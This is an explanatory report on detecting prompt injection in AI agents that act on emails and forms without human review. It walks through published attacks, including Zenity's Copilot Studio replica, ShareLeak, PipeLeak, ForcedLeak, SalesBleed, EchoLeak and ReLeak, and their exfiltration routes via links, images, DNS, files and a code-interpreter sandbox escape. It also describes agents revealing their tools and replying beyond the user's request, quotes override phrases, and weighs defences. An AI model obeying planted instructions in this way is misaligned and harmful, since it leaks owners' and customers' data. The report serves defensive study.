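# Detecting prompt injection in AI agents that act on messages without human review

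## What is an unattended agent, and why can a message mislead it?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, meaning software functions that send mail, look up a file or edit a record. Many agents work in conversation, where a person types a request and watches what comes back. In an unattended pipeline, an incoming email, web form or support ticket starts the agent, which acts before anyone has reviewed the message or the action. The agent's owner is the person or organisation it acts for and whose permissions it uses.

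Unattended agents are ordinary commercial products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documents 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. On six of the business platforms it covers, including Microsoft Copilot Studio, Google Gemini Enterprise and n8n, an event such as a new email can start a deployed agent, which then works through its task with no human involvement.

A message can mislead the agent because its owner gives it instructions as text, and anyone who can send it a message can also put text into its model's input. Indirect prompt injection is an attack that places instructions in content the agent will read, so that the agent follows them as if they came from its owner.

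### From incoming message to completed action

Suppose a wholesaler has put an agent on its accounts-payable mailbox. The agent reads mail from suppliers, creates a payment task in the accounting system for each invoice, and forwards the invoice to the manager who ordered the goods. It can search the company's supplier files to match invoices with orders. A message arrives from a known supplier's address with a routine invoice for pallets. The message also contains a request, written below the signature in white text on a white background, to forward the wholesaler's price agreement with a competing supplier to an outside address. This request is a planted instruction, which is a command an attacker has put inside the content. It is also a hidden instruction, because the model receives it but a person viewing the message does not see it.

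The first steps are much the same across products. Microsoft's *Event trigger overview* describes them for Copilot Studio, the company's tool for building agents. A trigger detects an event and sends the agent a payload, a block of plain text or structured data that describes the event and can include instructions from the builder. The agent receives the payload as a message and chooses one or more of the actions its builder has made available.

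In Microsoft's training exercise *Mission 10*, the learner builds a help-desk agent that acknowledges new tickets by email. The learner writes a trigger message that combines the ticket's content with an order to use the acknowledgement tool and the line "Do not wait for any user input." The learner later adds a formula that joins the submitter's name, the ticket's title and its free-text description. Whoever files the ticket therefore writes part of the message that starts the agent.

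After that a loop begins. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, write the model's input at step *t* as

H<sub>t</sub> = (T, A<sub>1</sub>…A<sub>t−1</sub>, O<sub>1</sub>…O<sub>t−1</sub>),

where T is the task, the A's are the agent's earlier actions and the O's are its observations, the results that tools returned. From this input the model generates the next action, which may contain tool calls. A tool call is a structured request to run a function with certain arguments, such as "forward mail" with a recipient and a document. The surrounding software runs the calls, appends the results to the input and invokes the model again. The loop stops when the model's output contains no further tool call. He and colleagues place the attacker's text among the observations, as when an assistant fetches a poisoned email during a job. In a triggered pipeline the text can arrive earlier still,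 inside the payload that sets the task. Either way it normally remains in the input for the steps that follow.

To process the pallet invoice, the agent normally makes three calls, which look up the purchase order, create the payment task and forward the invoice. If the planted instruction works, the agent makes two more, one to find the price agreement and one to forward it. The last call uses a tool that the agent needs anyway, and only the document and the recipient are wrong. According to He and colleagues, attacks that work through the arguments of authorised tools are generally harder to stop, because removing unneeded tools does not help against them.

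The calls run with the owner's permissions. In Copilot Studio, triggers can authenticate only with the credentials of the person who built the agent, and Microsoft requires authenticated actions to use those credentials too if the agent is to run autonomously. An action that asked a user for a password would interrupt the run, so the builder has to configure actions not to ask. Microsoft's *Add an event trigger* explains that the published agent then reacts automatically each time its trigger fires. Because the calls use the owner's permissions, the mail server receives the stolen price agreement as a message from the wholesaler's own account.

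### Orders and data in one sequence

The company Preamble privately reported the underlying flaw to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, according to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*. The name "prompt injection" became popular that September, when Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, discussed a demonstration by Riley Goodside. Goodside had asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an order to ignore the directions and output a joke phrase, and the model did so. Willison attributed the problem to developers joining their own instructions and someone else's text into one string.

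Willison took the name "prompt injection" from SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a field meant for something else, such as a user name. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the value separately, so the database engine never interprets the value as a command. *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) describes a similar fix in telephone networks, which once carried control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so whistling the right tone could operate the switch. A new standard in the 1980s moved the signals to a separate channel. Willison hoped language models could have an equivalent, with one input for instructions and another for data, but by April 2023 had added a note calling this extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

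A message can mislead an agent because its language model receives all its input as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. That sequence includes the builder's standing instructions, the owner's task and the supplier's email. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, concludes that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. The post describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that outsiders can induce to use privileges they don't have themselves.

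Developers use special markers to show where the system's instructions, the user's words and a tool's output begin and end, and they train the model to give each a different authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how closely a model's internal representation of a text's role follows these markers. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role markers and trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations, so that the classifier could learn only the markers' effect. When they then labelled user-style text as tool output, the classifiers for four models still gave it, on average, a 76 to 88 percent probability of being user text.

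The same measure predicted whether attacks would succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a secret file, the success rate rose from 2 percent for the planted commands that registered least strongly as user text to 70 percent for those that registered most strongly. The probed models had 20 to 120 billion parameters, and Ye and colleagues leave larger ones to future work. Still, the result fits the view that a model learns to treat a role marker as a cue, which the wording of a message can outweigh.

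In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker can plant instructions in web pages or documents that an application will later retrieve, rather than typing to the model directly, as early discussion had assumed. They named email as a delivery route and foresaw attacks with no human in the loop, against assistants that read mail, have access to personal data and send mail. The accounts-payable agent is an assistant of that kind.

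In most useful pipelines, an agent can't disregard every instruction in incoming mail, because messages legitimately carry requests, such as an invoice requesting payment. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, describe an email that asks for a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. Whether the agent should issue the refund depends on whether the approval is real, and hardly at all on whether the sentence contains an instruction. The agent may have no way to check the approval. They argue informally that an attacker can always supply a false claim that, if true, would make the action the attacker wants appropriate, and that a rule strict enough to reject all such claims will also reject true ones.

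Their experiments suggest that a polite request can be enough to mislead an agent. They gave Llama 3.3 70B, an open model well behind today's best, a mail tool and a user's request only to summarise messages. The model still sent a reply in 54.0 percent of cases where the email claimed that the assistant had prior authorisation, and in 49.8 percent where it didn't. The invented claim added little because the model was already going beyond the user's request without it.

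The owner's instructions can make an agent easier to mislead. If the owner tells an agent to complete the to-do list in a file that outsiders can edit, an outsider only has to add an item. He et al. exclude such cases from the attacks their defence tries to stop, because the owner has let outsiders decide what the agent does. An owner who tells an accounts-payable agent to "deal with whatever suppliers ask" comes close to doing the same.

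### Who looks, and when

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The paper treats that role as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. For agents that work from messages, the useful distinction is when a person checks their work, and there are four common arrangements.

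**A person approves each action.** The wholesaler's clerk sees the proposed tool call before it runs, including the recipient and document. The clerk still can't see the white text, but can see a request to forward a price agreement to an unfamiliar address. The protection depends on what the approval screen shows and whether the clerk reads it.

**A person starts each task.** The clerk opens the supplier's message and asks the agent to process it, but no one reviews the agent's tool calls before they run any longer. The clerk has at least looked at the message, so they might notice a visible instruction in it. They also know what result to expect, so they could notice an unexplained second forward within minutes.

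**A person reviews afterwards.** Now the trigger starts the agent, and nobody reads the message first or waits for a particular result. The reviewer has only the record of the run. In Microsoft's Copilot Studio, this is the Activity page, which shows triggers and reactions step by step. A reviewer who finds a false payment task in time can delete it, but the agent will already have sent the price agreement.

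Even if there is a record of what the agent did, no one reviews it. A successful injection comes to light only by accident or through an outsider, perhaps the competing supplier asking how its prices got out.

An agent is unattended if it acts before any human review, even if a review follows. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) makes the same distinction for email security. It treats the threat to an agent that processes mail on its own as fundamentally different from the threat to an adviser that a person asks whether a message is safe before deciding what to do.

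An owner may not know whether an agent needs approval before it acts. Staufer and colleagues found that actions by HubSpot's Breeze agents require approval by default, but agents that start from an automatic trigger can run in the background without it.

### What an attacker needs in order to steal data

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three conditions that together allow data theft: access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker can influence, and a way to send data out. The accounts-payable agent meets all three because it can search the supplier files, reads mail from outside the company, and has a forwarding tool that accepts any address. Without access to the files, the agent would have no price agreement to send, and if the tool accepted only internal addresses, this attack would fail at its last step. Exposure to outside content is harder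 to remove because reading supplier mail is the agent's job.

An agent can leak data without sending an email. Willison points out that any tool that makes a web request, even to load an image, can carry stolen information to an attacker. Attacks can also do more than steal data. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) lists altered files and arbitrary commands among the possible results, with effects that can persist after the run. A planted instruction can also create a payment task for a false invoice without using any private data.

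### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

A detector is any component that judges whether content contains a planted instruction or behaviour results from one. To use invented figures, suppose the wholesaler's agent receives 10,000 messages in a month, 100 of them attacks, and a detector checks each one.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attacks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless messages | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
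| Total | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of real attacks that the detector flags, here 90 of 100, or 90 percent. The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags, 99 of 9,900, or 1 percent. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are real attacks, 90 of 189, or about 48 percent. Slightly more than half of the flagged messages are harmless, despite the false positive rate of only 1 percent, because harmless messages are so much more common than attacks.

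Precision also depends on the proportion of messages that are attacks. If only 10 of the 10,000 messages were attacks, the same detector would catch about 9 and raise about 100 false alarms. Precision would fall to roughly 8 percent, with recall and the false positive rate unchanged. A published precision figure therefore means little without the proportion of attacks in the test.

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. It measures the agent and its defences together. Suppose the pipeline flags and holds back 90 of 100 attacks, and the agent carries out the hidden request in 4 of the 10 that get through. The rate is 4 percent of all attempts but 40 percent of those that reached the agent, so test results can differ widely depending on which figure a study reports. A study also needs to define success. He et al. check whether the run contains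 the tool calls the attacker wanted and, where feasible, inspect the final state of the environment. By that test, the attack succeeds if the agent forwards the price agreement, but not if it only mentions the white text in a note to the clerk.

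## Which attacks on such agents have been demonstrated, and which have happened?

Security researchers have made several commercial agents send private data to outsiders, often with a single message. There is much less evidence that criminals have done the same. In some demonstrations, the arrival of the attacker's message triggers the agent, while in others the message sits in a mailbox or customer record until an employee asks the agent for something.

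### A customer-service agent that any email could start

In October 2024 Microsoft released a video about a customer-service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey & Co had built in Copilot Studio. The agent monitors an inbox for client requests. For each request it looks up the client's earlier engagements, picks the most suitable consultant and emails that person the request with the relevant background, all without human involvement. The first part of Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes how the security company Zenity built a simplified replica of this agent and attacked it.

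Any new email in the replica's inbox started the agent, no matter who sent it. The agent could read a file listing which representative handled each account. It could also read records in Salesforce, a customer relationship management (CRM) system, which stores a company's data on its customers and its dealings with them. It could send email, and it had written instructions to route each request to the right representative. Zenity confirmed that the agent routed requests correctly before attacking it.

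The attacker in the demonstration had found the agent's inbox address but did not yet know what the agent could do. In the first email, the attacker told the agent to reply with the names of its knowledge sources, and it replied with the name of the account file. The attacker then asked for its tools in a second, almost identically worded email. The agent listed its email and Salesforce tools by their exact names and also revealed an internal Copilot Studio function that agents use to search their knowledge sources.

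Those names let the attacker write much more precise instructions. In the second part of Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, the next email asked for the contents of the account file by name, and the whole file arrived in the attacker's personal inbox within seconds. The file had only about ten rows, but Zenity estimates that the agent could leak about 100 rows at a time. Another email told the agent how to use its Salesforce tool to fetch customer records and where to send them. The agent sent dozens of full records, as many as would fit in one message. Zenity describes this as extracting the entire CRM, which is true of a small test database, but emptying a real company's database at that rate would take many emails.

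The attacker did not need to hide the instructions, because no person was reading the inbox. Zenity describes the text of its first email as quite clearly instructions, and a clerk who opened it would probably have been suspicious at once. A defence that looks only for hidden text would have missed all of these emails.

Like the theft in the pallet-invoice example, the attack used only tools the agent needed for its ordinary work, so removing unneeded tools would not have stopped it.

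Zenity reported the problem to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 13 March and issued a fix on 24 April. It rated the flaw critical and paid Zenity a bounty of $8,000. Microsoft did not explain the fix in detail, but Zenity Labs concluded from its own tests that Microsoft had mainly added a classifier that stops the malicious emails before they reach the agent. Zenity expects other phrasings, languages and cover topics to get past such a classifier, but its post does not demonstrate this.

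Zenity also advises builders to list the exact addresses that may trigger an agent. This would have stopped the demonstrated attack, in which the email came from an unknown sender. It suits an internal workflow better than a customer-service inbox, which must accept mail from people the company may not know yet. It also wouldn't stop an attacker who writes from a known customer's compromised account.

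Zenity attacked its own copy of McKinsey's agent, so the result does not show that the original would have leaked anything. Zenity also does not report how many attempts failed, so the demonstration gives no attack success rate. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) calls the report sobering, but also expresses an instinctive suspicion of security researchers on the grounds that so much of what they publish is overhyped. The best evidence against that suspicion here is that Microsoft reproduced the behaviour and changed its platform.

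### Instructions typed into a form

Attackers can inject prompts through web forms as well as emails. In April 2026, Capsule Security disclosed two such attacks, ShareLeak against Copilot Studio and PipeLeak against Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents. Capsule shared its findings before publication with CSO Online, which covered them in *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026).

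In ShareLeak, the attacker types an instruction into an ordinary field, such as comments, on a form in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared documents and lists. The software then joins this text to the agent's own instructions, as in Microsoft's help-desk exercise, and the model treats it as directions from the system. It reads the SharePoint lists the agent can access and emails out customers' names, addresses and phone numbers. According to CSO Online, the text passes from the form into the agent's run with no employee in between. ShareLeak therefore appears to be a second unattended case, this time in a product rather than a replica of a customer's agent.

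Capsule reported that Microsoft's safety mechanisms had flagged the behaviour as suspicious but that the data got out anyway. If this is right, the system detected the attack but didn't stop it, so a test of the detector alone would record a success even though the data was stolen. Capsule is the only source for this finding, and CSO Online does not specify which mechanism raised the flag or whether it could have stopped the run.

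CSO Online describes the flagged leak as part of Capsule's original discovery, and the patch as Microsoft's later response. Its account does not support the interpretation of Claw Times, a news site that took the same finding as proof that the patch had failed. According to Claw Times, Capsule reported the flaw on 24 November 2025 and Microsoft patched it on 15 January 2026. Microsoft made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

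Microsoft also listed ShareLeak in the public catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2026-21520, with a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) reproduces the ratings behind the score. An attacker needs no account and no special conditions, and the possible loss of confidentiality is rated high, but the effect on data integrity is rated as none. The score therefore reflects a leak and leaves out other harm a misled agent with different tools might do, such as altering a record.

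In the PipeLeak attack, the attacker submits an instruction through a public form for sales leads (potential customers). The instruction stays in the new lead's record until an employee asks the agent to review or process that lead. The agent then follows the instruction as part of the task, retrieves other leads' details and emails them to the attacker. Capsule showed that one form submission could extract many records.

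Salesforce accepted that the prompt injection was real but called the way data got out "configuration-specific", because customers could already have a person approve the agent's actions. Capsule blamed insecure defaults and objected that manual approval defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent. Capsule has the stronger case on defaults, since an optional control protects only customers who know they need it. Its objection to manual approval is weaker, because a company might reasonably let an agent sort leads by itself and still want a person to approve any email that contains customer data.

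Salesforce seems to have moved in that direction. Claw Times, citing VentureBeat, reports that the company fixed the specific scenario and made human confirmation the default for agents' email actions. Agentforce agents may still take other actions without human review.

The Hacker News (2025) described an earlier attack on Agentforce, ForcedLeak, in which researchers at Noma also put the injected instructions in the description field of a lead form. An employee's routine query about the lead triggered the attack. The agent sent the stolen data to a web domain on Salesforce's list of permitted destinations, rather than emailing it. The domain's registration had lapsed, so anyone could buy it for as little as $5.

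A further set of Agentforce weaknesses, SalesBleed, followed in September 2026. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports that these exposed CRM data through prompt injection combined with DNS exfiltration. Computers use DNS to look up the address behind a domain name. An attacker who controls a domain can receive the lookups for names under it, so a program that looks up a name containing stolen data sends that data to the attacker. *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the instruction again sat in a Salesforce record until an employee asked the AI to process that record.

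Agentforce leaked data through three different channels within about a year, while the way in stayed much the same. Requiring confirmation for emails would not by itself stop a leak through a DNS lookup. An owner who relies on blocking outgoing channels has to find all of them, including those that people don't usually think of as ways to send a message.

### EchoLeak and ReLeak

The best-known "zero-click" attacks have targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their mail and documents. In these attacks, the victim does not have to open a message or follow a link.

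The first of these was EchoLeak, which researchers at Aim Labs reported to Microsoft in January 2025 and which was fixed by 11 June. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, Willison (2025) describes it as an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. In the usual version, malicious instructions make the model find private data and write it into the address of a link. When someone clicks the link, their browser sends that address, including the data, to the attacker's server, which logs it. EchoLeak did not require anyone to click a link.

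A year later, the same team, now part of Cato Networks, presented three more zero-click chains against Copilot in *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December. All three start with an email that carries hidden instructions. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, explains that the email does nothing until its recipient asks Copilot an ordinary work question. Copilot then retrieves the email while searching for an answer, and the model follows the instructions in it. The chains differ in how they then get the data out.

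In the first, Copilot puts confidential information into the address of an image. The browser loads the image automatically, and Microsoft's Bing service fetches it, sending the information to the attacker's server. Antipov (2026) notes in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* that an earlier attack, SearchLeak, used a similar route through Bing but needed at least one click.

The second chain makes Copilot save a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file with a link that contains confidential data. Microsoft's background software later processes the file and follows the link. In Cato's tests, the data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if the employee never opened the file. An employee who watched the whole conversation would not have seen the data leave. A log of only the agent's own actions might also miss the transfer, because other software makes it.

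The third chain uses Copilot's code interpreter, which runs short programs in an isolated environment. Microsoft guarantees in its documentation that this environment has no network traffic in or out. The researchers broke the isolation and sent data directly to an outside server. The flaw's severity score was initially 7.4 and later rose to 8.6.

Microsoft's protections against planted instructions in Copilot failed to block any of the three chains. Cato's method helps explain why. Its researchers directed AI agents that wrote test cases, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attack. This partly automates the work of an adaptive attacker, who knows of a defence and adjusts the attack to it. A filter that blocks known wordings offers limited protection against someone who can easily generate and test new ones.

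Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Microsoft patched the code interpreter on 17 September, the generated files on 11 November and the Bing route on 15 November, so the last fix took roughly three months or more. Fixes took up to five months for EchoLeak, about seven weeks for ShareLeak and about two months for Zenity's emails. In all these cases the vendor had to make the repair, and an owner who didn't know about the flaw would have kept running the product until then.

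Most of the detail on ReLeak still comes from Cato's account. Two of the three catalogue entries had not been filled in when Faisal wrote, and Antipov could not confirm public severity scores for those two flaws. Antipov also notes that agents built in Copilot Studio can use the code interpreter, but nobody has confirmed that the flaw extended to them. If it did, an unattended agent could have sent data out without an email tool.

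### Zero-click does not mean unattended

In a "zero-click" attack, the victim doesn't have to do anything with the attacker's message. The attack may still require a person to use the agent, except in an unattended pipeline.

| Attack | Where the instruction enters | What starts the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Zenity's replica | Email | The email's arrival |
| ShareLeak | SharePoint form | The form's submission |
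| ForcedLeak | Public lead form | An employee's query about the lead |
| PipeLeak | Public lead form | An employee's request to review the lead |
| SalesBleed | Lead record | An employee's request to process the record |
| EchoLeak | Email | An employee's question to Copilot |
| ReLeak | Email | An employee's question to Copilot |

Official severity ratings do not reliably show whether an attack depends on a person doing something first. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a record of EchoLeak, includes a score of 7.5 with "user interaction" set to none. ShareLeak has the same base score and setting, although EchoLeak depended on an employee's question and ShareLeak apparently did not. The record also lists a second score of 9.3 for EchoLeak, which is a reason not to rank these attacks by score. An owner has to read how an attack starts to tell whether a published flaw affects an unattended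 agent.

An attacker who emails an unattended agent decides when it runs, while one who sends a poisoned email to a Copilot user has to wait for the user to ask a question that happens to retrieve it, and cannot choose that question. In Zenity's demonstration the agent also replied, so the attacker could learn the names of its tools from one email and use them in the next.

An attack that depends on a person prompting the agent becomes faster if the agent's owner automates that prompt. PipeLeak, for example, needed an employee to ask the agent to review a new lead. If a company has the agent review every lead as it arrives, the planted instruction can take effect without that request. The attacks in the lower rows of the table are therefore relevant to unattended agents too, even though the researchers demonstrated them with a person prompting the agent.

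### What attackers have tried

Criminals have started to plant instructions in real emails. Sublime Security, which sells email protection, saw one case on 22 October 2026 and described it in a post four days later. The email was an invoice fraud, which ordinarily works by persuading a person to pay, but it also carried a hidden forwarding request. The person cannot see that request, so it makes sense only if software reads the email and can forward it. The case is close to the accounts-payable example in the previous section, and it shows that someone considered such agents common enough to justify adding a few lines of text.

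To establish that an attempt caused a loss, though, an investigator would need to show that an agent received the message, obeyed it and sent something out. The message alone can establish only the first of these. Wider surveys have the same limit. Barracuda, another seller of email security, published findings on real attacks in October 2026, and Google scanned web pages for planted instructions in April. Such searches find planted instructions but do not show how many agents came across them or what those agents did.

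Attackers plant some instructions in email to fool an AI filter that decides whether a message is safe, so that an ordinary fraud reaches a person's inbox. They aim others at agents that can act. Counting both kinds together overstates how often attackers go after agents. Attacks on filters still matter to an owner whose agent sits behind one, because a message that fools the filter will reach the agent next.

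There is little public sign that criminals have exploited the product flaws. Cato knew of no affected customers or real attacks when it disclosed ReLeak. Microsoft labeled ShareLeak "Not Exploited", according to data reproduced by STAR Labs. Zenity attacked its own replica, so there was no outside victim. The lack of reported attacks is somewhat weaker evidence than it seems, because stolen data can leave as ordinary mail from the owner's account, and a company that doesn't record why its agent sent each email could be unable to report a theft.

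Most of these findings come from companies that sell security products. Zenity, Capsule, Noma and Cato sell them for AI, and Sublime and Barracuda for email. These companies have a reason to look for alarming cases and to describe them dramatically, as Zenity did with its phrase "entire CRM". The agents' vendors have a reason to play the findings down, as Salesforce did with "configuration-specific". The most reliable facts are those both sides accept. Microsoft confirmed that an email could hijack a Copilot Studio agent, Salesforce acknowledged the injection in PipeLeak, and Microsoft patched ShareLeak and all three ReLeak chains.

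## How can a message be screened before the agent reads it?

Microsoft's mail filter, Defender for Office 365, now blocks emails that contain prompt injections before they reach the mailbox, according to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026). A mail filter doesn't check text typed into forms, so it would have missed the text used in ShareLeak. An agent that takes in forms or tickets needs its own screen between the trigger and the model. It makes sense to run the checks that take the least compute first, starting with a check of the message's characters.

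### Invisible characters

Normalisation means converting a message to a standard form before a detector checks it or the agent reads it. Much of this involves removing characters that a program receives but a person can't see. The best known are the tag characters, numbered U+E0000 to U+E007F in Unicode, the standard that gives every written character a number. Microsoft describes this range as a shadow copy of the ordinary English letters, digits and punctuation. For example, U+E0041 is the invisible counterpart of capital A, which is U+0041.

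Unicode introduced tag characters to mark the language of a text, a use that has largely died out. Most fonts draw nothing for them, so an attacker can use them to hide a whole sentence between two visible words, and a language model may still read it. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026), a study of how readily models obey such text, cites earlier findings that models receive tag characters as distinct tokens. It also tests a second scheme that encodes each letter as eight zero-width characters, using one character for 0 and another for 1.

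A filter that removes only the tag range will miss the zero-width version. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) reports that 130 of 235 control and formatting characters had no visible effect when displayed in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file, but cautions that some of these might show up in other programs. Removing every invisible character can damage ordinary text, because Persian spelling relies on a zero-width character and many emojis use another to join their parts.

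Normalisation protects the agent only if the agent receives the cleaned text. If the pipeline cleans only the copy that goes to a detector, any hidden sentence is still in the agent's input. The pipeline should also record what it removed, because hidden text is suspicious. A supplier, for example, has little reason to put a hidden sentence in an invoice.

The accounts-payable message passes this stage untouched. Its hidden request consists of ordinary letters that happen to be white.

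### What Microsoft's signature caught

Searching for invisible characters can produce false positives, as Microsoft's telemetry from early 2026 shows. To find emails with hidden instructions to AI systems, its researchers wrote a rule that flagged any message containing a tag character, a type of invisible Unicode character. The first version kept flagging legitimate messages, all of which contained the flag emoji of England, Scotland or Wales. Unicode builds each of these emoji from a plain black flag followed by tag characters. In the Welsh flag, the tag characters spell "gbwls", and a closing tag marks the end.

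The researchers excluded the three flags. Most of the remaining hits were also harmless, and came from email-security gateways, mailbox providers and researchers forwarding or testing such messages. Microsoft treated these harmless hits as a baseline against which a real attack would stand out.

On 8 February 2026 the signature flagged about 21,000 messages. The next day it flagged more than 1.3 million, and by 11 February it was flagging more than 2.3 million a day. For about three months the volume stayed high on weekdays and fell to almost nothing at weekends, then it dropped sharply after 15 May.

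When the researchers examined a sample of the flagged messages, they found ordinary phishing that offered business loans and credit lines, with no instructions to an AI. The sender had inserted a single invisible character into words such as "funding" so that a filter looking for the word would miss it, while the recipient would still read it normally. Someone who knew only the signature's purpose could have mistaken these messages for a mass attack on AI agents.

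A sample can't rule out a few real hidden instructions among millions of messages. Still, finance-themed sender domains accounted for about 96 percent of the flagged volume, so the phishing campaign explains nearly all of the surge. The signature's precision in detecting instructions to AI was close to zero in those months. It detected unwanted mail very well, although Microsoft's other defences caught over 99 percent of the messages without relying on the tag characters.

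An owner therefore has good reason to distrust a message that contains a tag character outside a flag emoji, but the number of such messages is a poor measure of how often attackers target agents. The campaign also shows why normalisation has to come first. An invisible character can split a word in a planted instruction just as it splits "funding", and a later classifier may then fail to recognise the instruction.

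### Text that the page does not show

An HTML email or a PDF attachment can use styling to hide ordinary letters. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) lists many ways to do this. An attacker can match the text's color to the background, make the text tiny or transparent, place it outside the page or behind an image, or use a font that draws every letter as a blank. A screen with one rule for each method would miss any new method an attacker thought of.

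PhantomLint, Murray's open-source tool for PDF and HTML files, finds hidden instructions by comparing the text in the file with what appears on the page. It first searches each block of text for wording that resembles an instruction to a model. If it finds any, it renders the smallest area of the page that contains the block and uses optical character recognition (OCR) to read the visible text. It treats words that are in the file but missing from the OCR result as hidden, and raises an alarm if they overlap with the suspicious wording.

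The image of the pallet invoice ends at the signature, but the file continues with a request to forward the price agreement. Comparing the two would expose that request, but PhantomLint in its default setting would probably never reach the comparison. It first looks for wording similar to ten stock phrases, such as "ignore all previous instructions" and "give a positive review", and a request to forward a document is not much like any of them. Murray found many of the real documents for the tests by searching the web for similar phrases, so the results are better evidence for the comparison than for the tool's ability to recognise a new instruction.

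An owner could skip the phrase search and compare every block. This would produce more alarms, because marketing emails often contain a hidden line of preview text and OCR makes mistakes. Murray traced PhantomLint's false alarms on a large set of conference papers to OCR errors, such as those over non-English letters and very small print. Comparing every block would also take longer. Even with the phrase search, PhantomLint averaged 68 seconds per conference paper on a 2021 laptop, although a minute's delay is usually acceptable in a pipeline that pays invoices.

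### A request in plain sight

Suppose the attacker has taken over the supplier's mailbox and writes the request in normal black text, between the invoice total and the signature. The email says an auditor is reviewing pallet prices and asks for a copy of the wholesaler's agreement with the competing supplier to be sent to the auditor's address. The characters are ordinary, and the image matches the file.

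Checks for hidden text depend on a difference between what a person would see and what the software receives. When no person reads the messages, the attacker doesn't need to hide the request, as in Zenity's demonstration. If the request is in plain view, even a perfect check for hidden text would find nothing. These checks mostly catch attackers who expect a human reader or who have copied their method from attacks on assistants.

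OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces a more elaborate example, an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email looks like a colleague's follow-up to a meeting and lists action items about a restructuring. One item concerns an employee's name and address, and later paragraphs claim that the reader's assistant is authorised to submit those details to a "compliance validation system". In testing, the attack worked half the time when a user asked ChatGPT to do deep research on the day's emails.

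According to OpenAI, filters that classify incoming text don't usually catch such developed attacks. Detecting them becomes as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. The restructuring email offers one clue because it mentions an assistant, which most business mail has no reason to do. The auditor's request can work without mentioning one. Whether it is an attack depends on facts that are not in the message, as with the travel refund described earlier.

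### Trained text classifiers

A text classifier is a model, usually much smaller than the agent's, that learns from labelled examples to score texts. In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 20,000 English examples, about half of them attacks. The harmless examples included chatbot questions and ordinary tasks with data attached. They made many of the attacks by inserting a new instruction into this kind of data, sometimes after a phrase telling the model to ignore what came before. They took other attacks from a public hacking competition. The classifier receives the application's instructions and the incoming data as one string and scores how likely the string is to contain an injection.

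The owner then has to choose a threshold. If *s(x)* is the score of message *x*, the pipeline flags the message when

s(x) ≥ τ.

Jacob and colleagues set τ by first deciding how many false alarms are acceptable. They score a set of labelled examples, calculate the false positive rate at many thresholds, and choose one that comes close to the target. With a target of 0.1 percent, the wholesaler would expect about 10 false alarms a month among its 9,900 harmless messages.

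The default threshold can be a poor choice. In one evaluation, an early Meta classifier called Prompt Guard wrongly flagged 2.9 percent of harmless inputs at the default of 0.5. Raising the threshold to 0.99988 reduced that to about 1 percent, but the classifier also caught fewer attacks. The researchers set these thresholds on the same data they used for testing, and acknowledge that they should have used a separate set. An owner would do best to set the threshold using the company's own past mail, because invoices look very different from chatbot questions.

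A classifier's results depend heavily on what its developer counts as an attack, as Meta's current version shows. In Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, an example greeting scores 0.001 and an order to ignore previous instructions scores 1.000. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the classifier labels a text malicious only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. Meta dropped a separate "injection" label, for text that might cause a model to follow unintended instructions, because it found the aim "too broad to be useful". The request in the pallet invoice asks for a document and doesn't try to override anything, so it is harmless by Meta's definition. Whether the request is white or black makes no difference, because a classifier of this kind receives only the text.

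Classifiers also learn shortcuts. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) found that several treated words such as "ignore" as signs of an attack, even in harmless sentences. A supplier who writes "please ignore our previous invoice" could trigger such a classifier.

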